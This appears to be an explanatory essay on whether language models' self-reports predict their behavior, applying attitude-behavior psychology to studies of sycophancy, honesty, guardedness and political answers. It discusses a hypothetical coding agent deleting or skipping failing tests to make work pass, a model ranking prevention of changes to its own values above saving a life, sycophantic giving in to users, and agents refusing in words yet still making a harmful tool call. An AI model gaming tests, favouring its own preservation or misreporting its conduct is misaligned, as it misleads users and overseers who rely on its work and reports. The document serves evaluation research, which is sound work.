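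The models also differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an overall correlation of .75 and Qwen3 235B .72, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had −.53. On the honesty task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed policies less closely the more strongly it had endorsed them (−.73). Some models' answers matched their behavior closely and others' were useless or misleading, so the average of .40 doesn't describe a typical model.

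### Moving the task to a separate session

In the same-session runs, the model could read its own answers while it did the task. Anyone using self-reports to predict a deployed model's behavior can't count on this, because users usually start new conversations that contain no questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the same settings but put the questions and the task in separate sessions.

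On sycophancy, the correlation fell from .47 to −.07. The models' behavior changed much more than their self-reports, which correlated at .59 between the two kinds of session. The models never gave in to the user after answering questions about independent judgment, but they gave in on 43 percent of dilemmas after answering questions about deferring and on 55 percent with no questionnaire in the session. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost completely reversed their behavior between the two kinds of session. An auditor who asked these models about their independence and then tested it in the same conversation would have passed them, but the models would usually have given in to their users.

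Honesty held up better on average, at .53, but three models account for most of that figure. In separate sessions, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of .86, .95 and .97 on this task, while seven of the others had .15 or less.

Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (.66) kept a clearly positive correlation. Qwen3 235B's fell from .72 to −.14. Negative correlations on implicit bias lower the overall figure for most models, so a model with a negative overall correlation may still describe itself well on one task. Qwen3 235B, for example, had one of the highest correlations on honesty.

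One possible explanation is that nothing tied the two sessions together. A random seed and a randomness setting don't give a model a character that could carry over between sessions. To test this, the researchers gave each model 30 short character descriptions, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a youth pastor who enjoys video games, and used each one in both sessions.

The characters did make the self-reports steadier. The correlation between matched sessions rose from .01 to .61 for openness scores and from .53 to .67 for intention questions. But the characters did not restore the link between self-reports and behavior. That link rose only from −.07 to .09 for sycophancy and fell from .53 to .38 for honesty, and no model that had lost its overall link regained it. This fits the earlier result with the agreeable character, though it is a weaker test than it looks. Nobody knows how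 a discus thrower ought to play the card game, so steady behavior across characters isn't necessarily a failure to act in character.

### How policy wording can create a correlation

A more basic doubt is that the same-session correlations may reflect only a difference between the two policies. Questions about each policy supply 27 of the 54 observations. If both the rating and the behavior score change with the policy, the points form two clusters, and a line fitted through them slopes even when the rating and the score are unrelated within each policy.

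Suppose the two clusters are equally large and show no internal relation at all. Let their centers lie a apart in self-report and b apart in behavior, with both distances measured in standard deviations within a cluster. Then

r = ab / √[(4 + a²)(4 + b²)].

With both distances equal to 2, r is 4/8, or .50. This is a respectable correlation, but knowing that the model endorsed a policy more strongly than usual on one run would not help predict its behavior on that run.

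The plots by Kocielnik and colleagues show this pattern for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias. Only the card game shows a smooth trend within each policy. The researchers also ran a stricter check of whether behavior shifted most where self-reports shifted most. For each setting, they subtracted one policy's rating from the other's, did the same for the behavior, and correlated the two differences. The card-game correlation rose from .22 to .46, while the sycophancy correlation disappeared (−.02). The check doesn't suit honesty, because calibrated confidence and stable confidence are not opposites. The card game therefore offers the best evidence that reports and behavior move together from run to run, even though the matched questions had their weakest same-session correlation there.

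The wording of the questions may also act as a mild instruction. A model that has just rated a dozen statements about following independent judgment has read that phrase repeatedly and may then behave accordingly. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this and describe another way to get the same result, in which the model endorses whatever policy the questions present. In either case, the researcher's wording produces the correlation, which could appear even if the model had no lasting tendency for its answers to describe.

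This explanation doesn't work for the separate sessions, where the task came with no policy. In those sessions, the correlation depends mostly on whether a model gives its higher rating to the policy that fits its unprompted behavior. The three models with high honesty correlations did this. Their ratings are evidence of self-description, but each model only had to choose correctly between two options, and a model with no self-knowledge would do that half the time. A fairer test would use many policies or many situations per model.

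The comparison with the Big Five has the opposite problem. Trait questions mention no policy, so only a model's settings could make its trait scores vary, and those settings produced little but noise. An openness score that correlates at .01 with itself in a matched session can't correlate with anything else. Han and colleagues varied similar settings, so their low figures may have the same cause. In studies of people, by contrast, scores vary because the respondents are different people.

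The characters made openness vary reliably, which partly answers this objection. Even so, the Big Five predicted almost nothing. The highest correlation was .21, between openness and risk-taking in the same session, and it was not clearly different from zero. Broad traits seem to be poor predictors of what a model will do in a given task, but the gap of .60 between the two kinds of question on honesty exaggerates how much better the matched questions are.

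### A negative correlation that counts as a success

On implicit bias, the matched questions had a correlation of −.59, which Kocielnik and colleagues consider consistent with theory. The theory of planned behavior covers deliberate acts, while tests of implicit bias are meant to measure associations that people don't control. People who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it, and the researchers interpret the negative correlation as a similar effect in models trained to speak against stereotypes.

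The scoring suggests a simpler explanation. Stereotyped sorting counts as following the "fast, intuitive" policy and as breaking the "unbiased" one. The models sorted the words in nearly the same stereotyped way whichever policy the questions had mentioned. A model that always sorts by stereotype but says it prefers unbiased sorting will therefore get a negative correlation, even if its intentions have no effect on its bias. When the researchers used the raw bias scores and compared matched runs, the correlation was only .16. People's self-reported prejudices usually have a weak positive correlation (.15 to .25) with their implicit test results, so −.59 is not the usual human pattern either.

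The study's headline total counts this result as a success. Out of 77 combinations of model, task and question type, the study reports that 41 were significant in the direction that theory predicts, and eight of these are negative correlations on implicit bias. Without that task, 33 of the remaining 66 combinations were significantly positive and nine were significantly negative. The positive correlations still clearly outnumber the negative ones, so the matched questions do carry some information within a session. But the eight implicit-bias results count against relying on a model's self-reports, because those models sorted with bias after reporting that they would not.

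### When asking changes the act

Psychologists had already found that questions can change the behavior they are meant to predict. In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980), Steven Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would do something socially desirable, such as giving time to a charity. They predicted they would agree more often than people who hadn't been asked for a prediction actually did. But when they later received the real request, they also agreed more often than those people, which brought their behavior closer to their predictions.

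Researchers now call this the question–behavior effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood et al., 2016) pooled the experiments and found that the effect is real but small on average. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Answering may make an attitude come to mind more easily later, or people may feel uncomfortable about failing to do what they said they would.

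The effect can be far larger in language models than is typical in people, as in the fall in sycophancy from 55 percent to zero. It can also occur when the questions don't mention the act. When models filled in the Big Five questionnaire and then judged the dilemmas in the same session, they gave in to the user on 17 percent of the dilemmas, compared with 55 percent without a questionnaire. In the card game they turned over an average of 13.2 cards per round after the Big Five, compared with 8.9 without it. Only implicit bias stayed about the same.

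Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that when a model describes itself, it adds traits and values to the text it then continues. That is plausible, but any long exchange before the task might have a similar effect. Comparing the self-description questionnaire with an equally long one on an unrelated topic, such as geography, would help to separate the two explanations.

A researcher can question a language model and then observe its behavior in a new session, without the earlier questions in its context. Psychologists can't do this with people, who may remember a questionnaire for weeks. Some of the correlation between intention and behavior in people may therefore come from their having been asked about their intentions, though this effect is too small to explain most of it.

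An experiment can use three groups of runs. In the first, the model only answers the question. In the second, it only does the task, and in the third, it answers and then does the task. Comparing the answers in the first group with the behavior in the second shows whether self-reports predict what the model does when it hasn't been asked first. Comparing behavior in the second and third groups shows how much asking the question changes it. LaPiere took a similar precaution by also writing to places he had never visited.

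A large question–behavior effect could be useful. If a few questions about independent judgment stop a model from giving in to users, a developer might put them at the start of every conversation. But the questions would then act as an instruction, and the developer would still learn nothing from the answers about how the model behaves without the questions.

### Political principles and Swiss ballots

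Studies using political questionnaires have repeatedly placed chat models to the left of center. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked whether models would also vote that way. He gave 66 models the policy questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national ballot proposals and told them to answer yes or no. One refused to answer for nearly all of the German summaries, which left eight for the main comparison.

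The models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing parties on the questionnaire, but on the ballots they tended to agree most with parties of the center and center-right. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it favored on the ballots (rank correlation of −.25). Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A general policy questionnaire would not reveal their habit of voting against change of any kind.

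With eight models, though, a correlation of −.25 is compatible with a moderately strong link in either direction. The contrast between general and specific questions is also less sharp than the title suggests. One Smartvote question asks about a specific policy, a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Smartvote allowed four answers and measured agreement with individual politicians, while the ballots allowed two and measured agreement with official party recommendations. Because no vote counted, both instruments collected only verbal responses, as in LaPiere's work in France and England. Barmettler shows that answers to one political questionnaire are a poor guide to answers on another, which is a narrower finding than a gap between principle and practice.

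### The same choice in a different context

Questionnaires for models leave out context more often than the other three elements of the compatibility principle. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the context while keeping the choice the same. They asked five models to choose between pairs of options, either with no further context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. In another, the models compared 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or avoiding being shut down.

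Context changed the country choices much more often than rewording did. For Llama 3.3 70B, 37 percent of comparisons between contexts (22 of 60) showed a significant difference. When the researchers only paraphrased the question, 10 percent of the tests were significant, and when they changed the randomness setting, 5 percent were. Getting the same answer to several rewordings of a question therefore doesn't show that the answer will hold when the model is doing something else.

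The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of .96, but finer comparisons changed more. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values or design above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts. The bare question, which earlier studies had treated as neutral, was often one of the more unusual contexts.

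These choices took place in imaginary writing tasks, so they don't show that a model's conduct changes as much as its answers do. Trhlik and colleagues also leave open whether the context changes the model's preferences or its guess about what the reader of a school essay expects. Either way, a question should describe the job the model will be doing when it faces the choice.

### From "I value honesty" to a deleted test

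Suppose a company uses a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs. Programmers check their code with tests, small programs that report a failure when the code doesn't work as it should. A user asks the agent to fix a bug and get all the tests passing. The agent can repair the code, admit that it couldn't, or delete the failing test. The company wants to know how often the agent will delete the test, and someone suggests asking the agent whether it values honesty.

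| Step | Element added | What the model rates or answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | I value honesty. |
| 1 | Action | I delete things that would show my work has failed. |
| 2 | Target | I delete a failing test that has correctly caught a bug. |
| 3 | Context | A user has asked me to get all the tests passing. I can edit every file, and three attempted repairs have failed. I delete the failing test. |
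| 4 | Time | In the next 100 runs of this job, in how many will I delete the failing test before handing the work back? |

Nearly every chat model would agree with the opening statement, so agreement doesn't distinguish an agent that deletes tests from one that doesn't. Adding the action rules out many other things honesty might mean, such as citing sources correctly or telling the user frankly that their design is poor. But the wording could still refer to an error log or an embarrassing comment in the code, so Step 2 names the test. It also includes the detail that the test has caught a real bug, because good programmers do delete outdated tests.

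Step 3 gives a reason the model might be tempted to delete something. Without it, the model may describe what it does when the first repair works. To match the context fully, the session with the question should also include the agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions. Step 4 sets the period and asks for a number, which is easy to compare with a count. A number may also predict behavior better than a rating, as it did in Courneya and McAuley's exercise study. Some researchers have matched the question to the behavior even more closely by showing models the exact test items.

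An agent can get around a test without deleting it. It can mark the test as "skip", comment it out or rewrite it so that it always passes. If the question mentions only deletion but the company counts all of these, an accurate answer will look too low. The company should first decide what counts, then use the same definition in the question and in the measure of behavior.

The company should then ask the question in one set of sessions and run the job in another. A third set, with the question followed by the job, would show whether asking makes the agent behave better. A single job gives only one prediction to compare with one count, which can reveal a level error but not an ordering error. To detect an ordering error, the company needs perhaps 30 different jobs, with easy and hard bugs and strict and relaxed users, and a prediction for each. It can then check whether the agent deletes tests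 more often in the jobs where the agent predicted more deletions.

Rare acts also take many runs to measure. If the agent deletes the test in 1 percent of runs, then 20 runs will contain no deletion about 82 percent of the time, and an agent's prediction that it would never delete the test will seem accurate. The company would need about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one deletion.

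The final question also has a problem that is harder to fix, because it describes something the agent shouldn't do. Developers train models to describe and endorse good conduct, so the answer may be zero whatever the agent does with the files. Matching the question more closely to the act won't correct this. The implicit-bias questions also named the task and the way of doing it, yet most of the models endorsed unbiased sorting more strongly and then sorted by stereotype.

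## Adding up many acts

A company that wants to know how often its coding agent deletes failing tests has to ask the agent about that specific act. Many questions are broader, such as whether one model is generally more cautious than another. By the compatibility principle, a researcher with a broad question should measure behavior just as broadly, by recording many different acts and adding them into one index. Psychologists call this aggregation, and Ajzen and colleagues treat it as a special case of compatibility. In 1931, Thurstone wrote that researchers could arrange acts on a scale much as they arrange opinions, and that the two scales would probably correlate highly.

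### From one act to an index

Fishbein and Ajzen tested the idea in 1974 by measuring people's attitudes toward religion with several questionnaires and asking which of 100 religious behaviors they performed. Ajzen and colleagues report that the attitudes typically predicted any one behavior poorly but correlated .61 to .71 with the total across all 100. A churchgoer who gives money and another who organizes picnics can get the same total, so neither looks inconsistent with their attitudes.

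The participants reported their own behavior, though, which may have inflated these correlations. Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, avoided this by measuring the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a medium-sized town, then giving each of them real opportunities to act on those attitudes over eight months. On average, attitude correlated .29 with a single act and .62 with an index of all the acts, so the variance explained rose from 8 percent to 38 percent. With 44 people, the true value of the second correlation could lie between about .40 and .77, but even .40 would be a clear improvement on .29.

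Sivacek and Crano's study of the proposed graduation exam shows the same gain with only three acts. Across all students, attitudes correlated .34 to .43 with each act (signing the petition, volunteering and pledging hours) and .60 with a scale combining all three. Among the third of students the exam would affect most, the combined scale raised the correlation to .82.

Even a general tendency to like or dislike things can predict behavior if the measure of behavior covers enough activities. Hepler and Albarracín asked people how much they liked 16 unrelated things, including taxidermy, politics and soccer. People who tended to like things reported doing more different activities in daily life.

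### Averaging over occasions and over acts

Seymour Epstein made a related case in 1979, but he averaged behavior over occasions. On any one day, a person's behavior depends partly on their mood, the people around them and what else happened that day. As *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* (2019) explains, these influences tend to cancel out over many occasions, and Epstein found that reliability rose as he added more of them. Reliability is the extent to which a measurement agrees with a repeat of itself. If behavior on one occasion correlates p with behavior on another, the average of k occasions correlates with the average of k others at

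kp / (1 + (k − 1)p).

If the correlation between single occasions is p = .30, averages over two separate sets of 20 occasions correlate at 6/6.7, or about .90. Psychologists have found correlations of about this size between people's average behavior over one set of days and their average over another.

Averaging over occasions doesn't remove the effect of a cause that is present every time. A woman who cares about the environment but has no car may never take her bottles to a distant recycling center, so even a year of observations would understate her concern. Averaging over different acts helps because she can still sign a petition or turn down the heating.

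Ajzen and colleagues therefore argue that adding up different acts improves validity as well as reliability, because the index comes closer to measuring what the researcher has in mind. A perfectly reliable record of whether landlords refuse to rent to people with a mental illness would still measure only renting, and discrimination also occurs in hiring, friendship and much else.

### How much an index gains

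A short calculation gives the size of the gain. If the attitude and each of k acts are scored on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1, the correlation between any two of them is the average product of their scores. Let each act correlate r with the attitude and p with every other act.

The average product of the attitude and the sum of the acts is then kr, since each act contributes r. The variance of the sum contains a 1 for each of the k acts and a p for each act paired with each other act, which makes k + k(k − 1)p. Dividing kr by the square root of this variance gives the correlation between the attitude and the index:

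R = kr / √(k + k(k − 1)p) = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)p).

| Correlation of one act with the attitude (r) | Correlation between acts (p) | 1 act | 5 acts | 20 acts | 100 acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | .10 | .20 | .38 | .53 | .61 |
| .20 | .50 | .20 | .26 | .28 | .28 |
| .02 | .10 | .02 | .04 | .05 | .06 |

With r = .20 and p = .10, most of the gain comes from the first 20 acts, and the correlation can't exceed r/√p, or .63, however many acts are added. When the acts closely resemble each other (p = .50), adding more barely raises the correlation. Asking someone to sign 20 similar petitions is not much better than asking them to sign five. When single acts barely correlate with the attitude (r = .02), the correlation stays near zero even with 100 acts.

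The ceiling depends on what else the acts have in common. In the earlier collection-plate example, attitude was one of ten equal causes of a gift and correlated .32 with it. Suppose 20 religious acts each have ten equal causes and share only the attitude. Any two acts then correlate at .32 × .32, or .10, and the index of 20 correlates .83 with the attitude. Real acts also share causes such as income, free time and habit. An index adds these up along with the attitude, which is why the ceiling in the first row of the table is .63 rather than 1.

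The formula also holds when the correlations differ from act to act, provided r and p are averages and every act has equal weight. If Weigel and Newman's index weighted acts equally, a rise from .29 to .62 means that the acts correlated with each other at less than about .22 on average, however many there were. Whether a resident had done one thing for the environment was therefore a poor guide to whether they would do another. Even so, the index shows that the residents had a consistent attitude toward the environment.

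### A questionnaire written for language models

Han and colleagues used questions about human personality to predict what models did in single tasks. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) instead wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and compared the models' answers with their behavior across many requests.

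The 300 items consisted of 240 statements for the model to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 short scenarios with four possible responses. One statement reads, "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Contreras put each item to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times per model, each in a new session. He then used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, and kept 100 of the statements, sorted into five groups. Each group gives a score for one trait: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness or verbosity.

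The models described themselves very consistently, though consistent answers alone don't make a questionnaire good. Scores from one half of the runs correlated at .965 or higher with scores from the other half, and answers to items within each group agreed closely. The same five groups of items appeared when Contreras analyzed the two halves separately.

To measure behavior, he wrote 20 casual requests of the kind users make, with four intended to bring out each trait. One of the boldness requests, for restaurant recommendations, leaves room for the model to be opinionated. Each model answered every request five times, for a total of 2,500 answers. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the answers on all five traits, giving a median of 37 ratings per model. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also rated the full set, except that none judged models from its own developer.

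| Trait | What a high score means | Self-report and human ratings (95% interval) | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and human ratings, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, structures answers | .18 (−.21 to .46) | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgment | −.10 (−.54 to .23) | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
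| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests, is cautious | −.14 (−.49 to .16) | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | .10 (−.33 to .47) | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 (−.18 to .70) | .53 | .31 | .71 |
| Average | | .09 (−.07 to .18) | .51 | | |

All these correlations are calculated across models, so they test whether the models that claim more of a trait also show more of it. On average they hardly do. The correlation between self-report and human ratings is .09, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance. Human raters and model judges agreed with each other at .51, so the models did differ in ways that observers could see, but the self-reports mostly didn't reflect those differences.

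### Correcting for unreliable ratings

A low correlation can also come from poor measurement of the behavior. If raters disagree about which models are cautious, even a perfectly accurate self-report will correlate weakly with their ratings. Charles Spearman worked out a correction for this in 1904. Random error in either measurement shrinks the correlation, so that

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the self-report × reliability of the ratings).

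Dividing the observed correlation by the square root therefore estimates what the correlation would be without random error. The square root is also the highest correlation that even a perfect self-report could be expected to reach.

To estimate the reliability of the human ratings, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into two random halves and correlated the halves across the 25 models. He then adjusted this correlation with the formula for averaging over occasions, since the full set has twice as many ratings as each half. For guardedness, a correlation of about .45 between halves becomes .90/1.45, or .62. The self-reports had a reliability of .975, so the ceiling on their correlation with the ratings is √(.975 × .62), or .78. Correcting for this changes the observed correlation from −.14 to −.18, so noise in the ratings cannot explain why it isn't positive.

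Guardedness is the most informative of the failures because people and model judges agreed about it more than about any other trait, and even the top of its interval, .16, rises to only about .21 after correction. The top of the interval for boldness is .47, or .67 after correction, so the data don't rule out a fairly strong link between how bold models say they are and how bold people find them.

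Verbosity is the exception to the general failure. Its correlation of .40 is 71 percent of a ceiling of only .56, which suggests that models may report fairly accurately how wordy they are compared with other models. But the correction also widens the interval around .40, which runs from −.18 to .70. Dividing both ends by .56 gives a range from about −.3 to above 1, the highest possible correlation.

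Other evidence for verbosity is mixed. Within single requests, self-reported verbosity correlated with the ratings at an average of .22, and the correlation was positive for 13 of the 20 requests. It rose to .40 when Contreras combined the requests, much as it would for a person's acts. For the other four traits, the average within single requests was indistinguishable from zero, and combining the requests produced no clear correlation. However, self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12) and was only a little better at predicting how often the model offered further help (.35). Word count is an imperfect check because the questionnaire asks about extra material the user didn't request, and a short answer can contain a lot of that.

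### How firm the result for guardedness is

Some models described themselves very differently from how people saw them. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report put it slightly below average on guardedness, but human raters put it 1.92 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-report put it 1.98 standard deviations below average, while raters put it slightly above.

Contreras suggests that training may lead models to call themselves careful whatever they do. But the models' answers varied, with average guardedness scores ranging from 2.77 to 4.67 on the five-point scale. Training may well affect these answers, but it would have to affect different models differently to produce an ordering error this large.

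A more serious concern is that Contreras's index averaged the guardedness ratings over all 20 requests, 16 of which were meant to bring out other traits. The guardedness items mostly concern refusals and ambiguous requests, and a model has little reason to refuse a request for restaurant tips. The raters may have agreed on which models sounded cautious in such answers without measuring the kind of caution the questionnaire covers. On the four requests designed to bring out guardedness, the correlation was .35, with an interval from −.05 to .62, and it was positive for each request.

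The compatibility principle supports using those four requests, but they are a small sample, with only six to nine human ratings per model on average. The equivalent analysis for responsiveness gave a correlation of −.42, based on human ratings with a reliability of about zero. Across all five traits, the average correlation on the matching requests was .01. Contreras reasonably treats these results as hypotheses for further research. Testing whether models can report their own caution would require perhaps 50 requests that could prompt a model to be overcautious, instead of four.

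A scoring mistake can easily distort an index, as it did in an earlier version of the study. For about half of the original statements, agreement meant less of the trait, and Contreras at first averaged some of these items without reversing them. The faulty guardedness score correlated −.42 with the correct one, and its positive correlation with behavior disappeared when he fixed the scoring.

### What 25 models can show

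Contreras studied 25 models but estimates that it would take about 50 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of .40. So the study gives good evidence against a strong average link between self-report and behavior, but little evidence about any one trait. The verbosity correlation ranged from .20 to .47 depending on which single developer's models were left out.

The self-reports also depended on the form of the question. Models' scores on the rated statements were unrelated to their scores on the scenarios (an average correlation of −.07), even though Contreras wrote both to cover the same tendencies. This weakens the case that models have a stable but mistaken description of themselves. They may answer one way on a rating scale, another way in a multiple-choice scenario and a third way to an ordinary user. People's questionnaire answers also vary with the format, but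 researchers would doubt a personality test if two versions of it ranked the same people in unrelated orders.

The choice of judge also affected the result. Self-reported responsiveness correlated .53 with the model judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings. The difference was only just statistically significant in a single test (p = .04), and would not have been after correcting for the five traits tested. It remained when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. This may be because the model judges and the models they rated have learned a similar idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. A researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that self-reports of responsiveness work well.

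### Values across everyday questions

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, also averaged behavior over many situations, but they compared traits and values within each model. They gave eight open-source models two questionnaires on ten basic values, such as security and hedonism, and two on the Big Five. For behavior, they used 104 real queries from chatbot users and advice seekers, each with five prepared replies. Researchers had earlier used ratings from 681 people to establish which values and traits each reply expressed. Song and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply, then averaged these probabilities to rank that model's values and traits.

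The two value questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average rank correlation of .74, and the two Big Five questionnaires agreed at .77. Agreement between the questionnaires and the replies was much lower, at .31 and .28 for values and .26 and .11 for traits. Correlations varied widely between models. Qwen 2.5 72B had correlations of .64 to .90, while Gemma 3 27B had −.50 and −.80 for traits. With only five traits to rank, though, swapping the top and bottom traits in an otherwise identical ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to −.60.

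With this method, nobody has to judge what a model wrote, but the replies being compared aren't the model's own. A long reply is also less probable than a short one because it contains more words, which could lower the measured score for any value that people associate with longer replies. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with probability per token (a word or part of a word), and the gap between the two kinds of agreement remained. They also tested the comparison on people, who identified more with replies that matched their own questionnaire scores, so the questionnaires and the replies measure related things.

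Consistent answers can be a poor sign of accuracy, partly because questionnaire items often make it obvious which trait they measure. In the same study, Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make this less obvious, and models' answers to items on the same trait became less consistent. A model that recognizes ten items as being about kindness can give all ten the same rating, which makes the questionnaire look reliable whatever the model does when a user asks for advice.

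### When one rare act matters

An index is useful when we want to know how someone usually behaves. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* argues that people are generally describing usual behavior when they call somebody friendly or conscientious, and that they need to know about it when they choose a roommate or an employee. But an employer may care more about one theft than about years of punctuality.

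Suppose a company scores two coding agents on 20 kinds of honest behavior, one of which is leaving failing tests in place instead of deleting them. Agent A behaves honestly 95 percent of the time on all 20. Agent B behaves honestly 98 percent of the time on the other 19, but it deletes failing tests half the time. Agent B's average is 95.6 percent, so it ranks as more honest even though it deletes failing tests ten times as often as Agent A.

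The earlier calculation shows how little an index reveals about any one of its parts. The correlation between an index and one of the k acts in it is

√[(1 + (k − 1)p) / k].

With 20 acts and p = .10, the correlation between a single act and the index is .38. So a self-report that predicted the index perfectly, but contained no further information about test deletion, could explain only about 15 percent of the variance in that act. For an act outside the index that also correlates .10 with each of the 20, the figure is 7 percent.

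Rare acts have even less influence when the researcher only counts acts. An act that an agent does 1 percent of the time has a variance of .01 × .99, or about .01, while one it does half the time has a variance of .25, so the common act contributes about 25 times as much variance to the total. Standardizing the acts removes this imbalance, but a single occurrence of the rare act then counts as about ten standard deviations, so one unlucky run could decide which agent ranks worst.

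For an act like this, the company can still average over occasions, as Epstein did, but it should keep the deletion rate separate from the other 19 measures.

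## When the act is harder than the answer

In 1963, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that LaPiere's hotels and restaurants may not have contradicted themselves. Refusing Chinese guests by letter is easier than refusing a smiling couple at the desk, which is awkward and might cause a scene. Someone with a moderate prejudice will refuse by letter but not in person, and this is no more inconsistent than a student of moderate ability solving the easy problems on a math test and failing the hard ones.

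### The one inconsistent combination

Campbell argues that refusing guests by letter and refusing them at the desk express the same prejudice, but that refusing at the desk requires a stronger prejudice. An owner might refuse in both situations, only by letter, only at the desk, or in neither.

| | Serves the couple | Turns the couple away |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts Chinese guests by letter | Little prejudice | Inconsistent |
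| Refuses them by letter | Moderate prejudice | Strong prejudice |

Only an owner who promised to accept Chinese guests and then turned the couple away would be inconsistent, like a student who solves the hard problems and fails the easy ones. At most one of LaPiere's replies could fit this pattern, since only one establishment turned the couple away. Nearly all the replies came from establishments that said they would refuse Chinese guests but accepted the couple in person.

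This fits Campbell's account but hardly tests it. Only one reply was a yes, so the top right cell would almost certainly have been empty even if letters and conduct were unrelated. A proper test needs more varied hotels. If half of them accepted by letter, a third turned the couple away, and letters and conduct were unrelated, a sixth of the hotels would fall in the top right cell, whereas Campbell's account predicts almost none.

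Nor does the account make the letters any better as forecasts, though it does explain why they contained such a large level error.

### Disposition minus difficulty

Campbell first proposed a strict rule, developed by Louis Guttman, that anyone who does a hard act also does every easier one. Real people break this rule all the time, if only because they forget things. Florian Kaiser and co-workers later revived Campbell's idea with a looser model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, which predicts only how probable an act is. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, describe attitude and cost as compensating for each other, so that a stronger attitude overcomes a higher cost. In the Rasch model, the probability of an act is

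P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))),

where θ is the strength of the person's disposition and δ is the difficulty of the act. When the two are equal, P is 50 percent. Each further unit of disposition multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose refusing by letter has a difficulty of −1 and refusing at the desk a difficulty of 5.

| Owner's prejudice (θ) | Refuses by letter | Refuses at the desk |
|---|---|---|
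| −2 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 88% | 2% |
| 4 | 99% | 27% |

The middle owner nearly always refuses on paper and nearly always serves the guests, with no change in attitude. If chance affects the letter and the visit separately, this owner will accept by letter but refuse in person about 0.2 percent of the time. A few cases in this inconsistent cell would therefore not refute the model.

Most of the evidence for Kaiser's version concerns protecting the environment. In *How do we know we are measuring environmental attitude?*, Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel analyzed questionnaires from 787 residents of four German communities. Fifty items covered what people had done, and 48 covered the variables in the theory of planned behavior. Scores from the two sets correlated .83 after correction for measurement error. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that all 98 items measure a single attitude and differ mainly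 in how hard they are to endorse. But the residents reported their own acts, which may have inflated the correlation.

The model also assumes that the same acts are hard for everyone. Kaiser and Wilson expect this to hold roughly within a society, where an act takes most people similar effort, time and money and brings them similar disapproval, but they want researchers to check the assumption each time.

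### Excusing any gap afterward

Researchers can explain any result if they see it before deciding how hard each behavior is. If the owners in LaPiere's study had welcomed Chinese guests by letter and then turned them away, someone could have said that promising hospitality is easier than providing it. Campbell worried about a related circularity, in which researchers infer an attitude from certain acts and then use that attitude to explain the same acts.

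Kaiser and Wilson reply that researchers can measure attitudes separately from the behavior they want to explain. Using data on the 1984 US presidential election, they estimated attitudes from people's beliefs and feelings about the candidates, leaving out the voting intentions and reported votes they wanted to explain. They also want researchers to predict the order of difficulty in advance and then compare it with the data.

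The same precaution would work for LaPiere's hotels. Suppose a researcher found that hotels refuse travelers with dogs 80 percent of the time by letter and 20 percent at the desk. In the Rasch model, that makes refusing at the desk about 2.8 units harder than refusing by letter. If owners were all alike and 92 percent refused Chinese guests by letter, the model would then predict that about 42 percent would turn them away in person. Almost none did, so the awkwardness of refusing at the desk, as measured with dogs, would be too small to explain LaPiere's result. The figures for dogs are invented, but the example shows how other data can measure difficulty and rule it out as a sufficient explanation.

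### Refusing in words and acting through tools

A language model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured commands to query a database, send a message or change a file. Refusing a harmful request in words resembles refusing guests by letter in LaPiere's study, and withholding the tool call resembles turning them away at the desk. If refusing in words is easier than withholding the call, a moderately cautious model will refuse and then make the call anyway.

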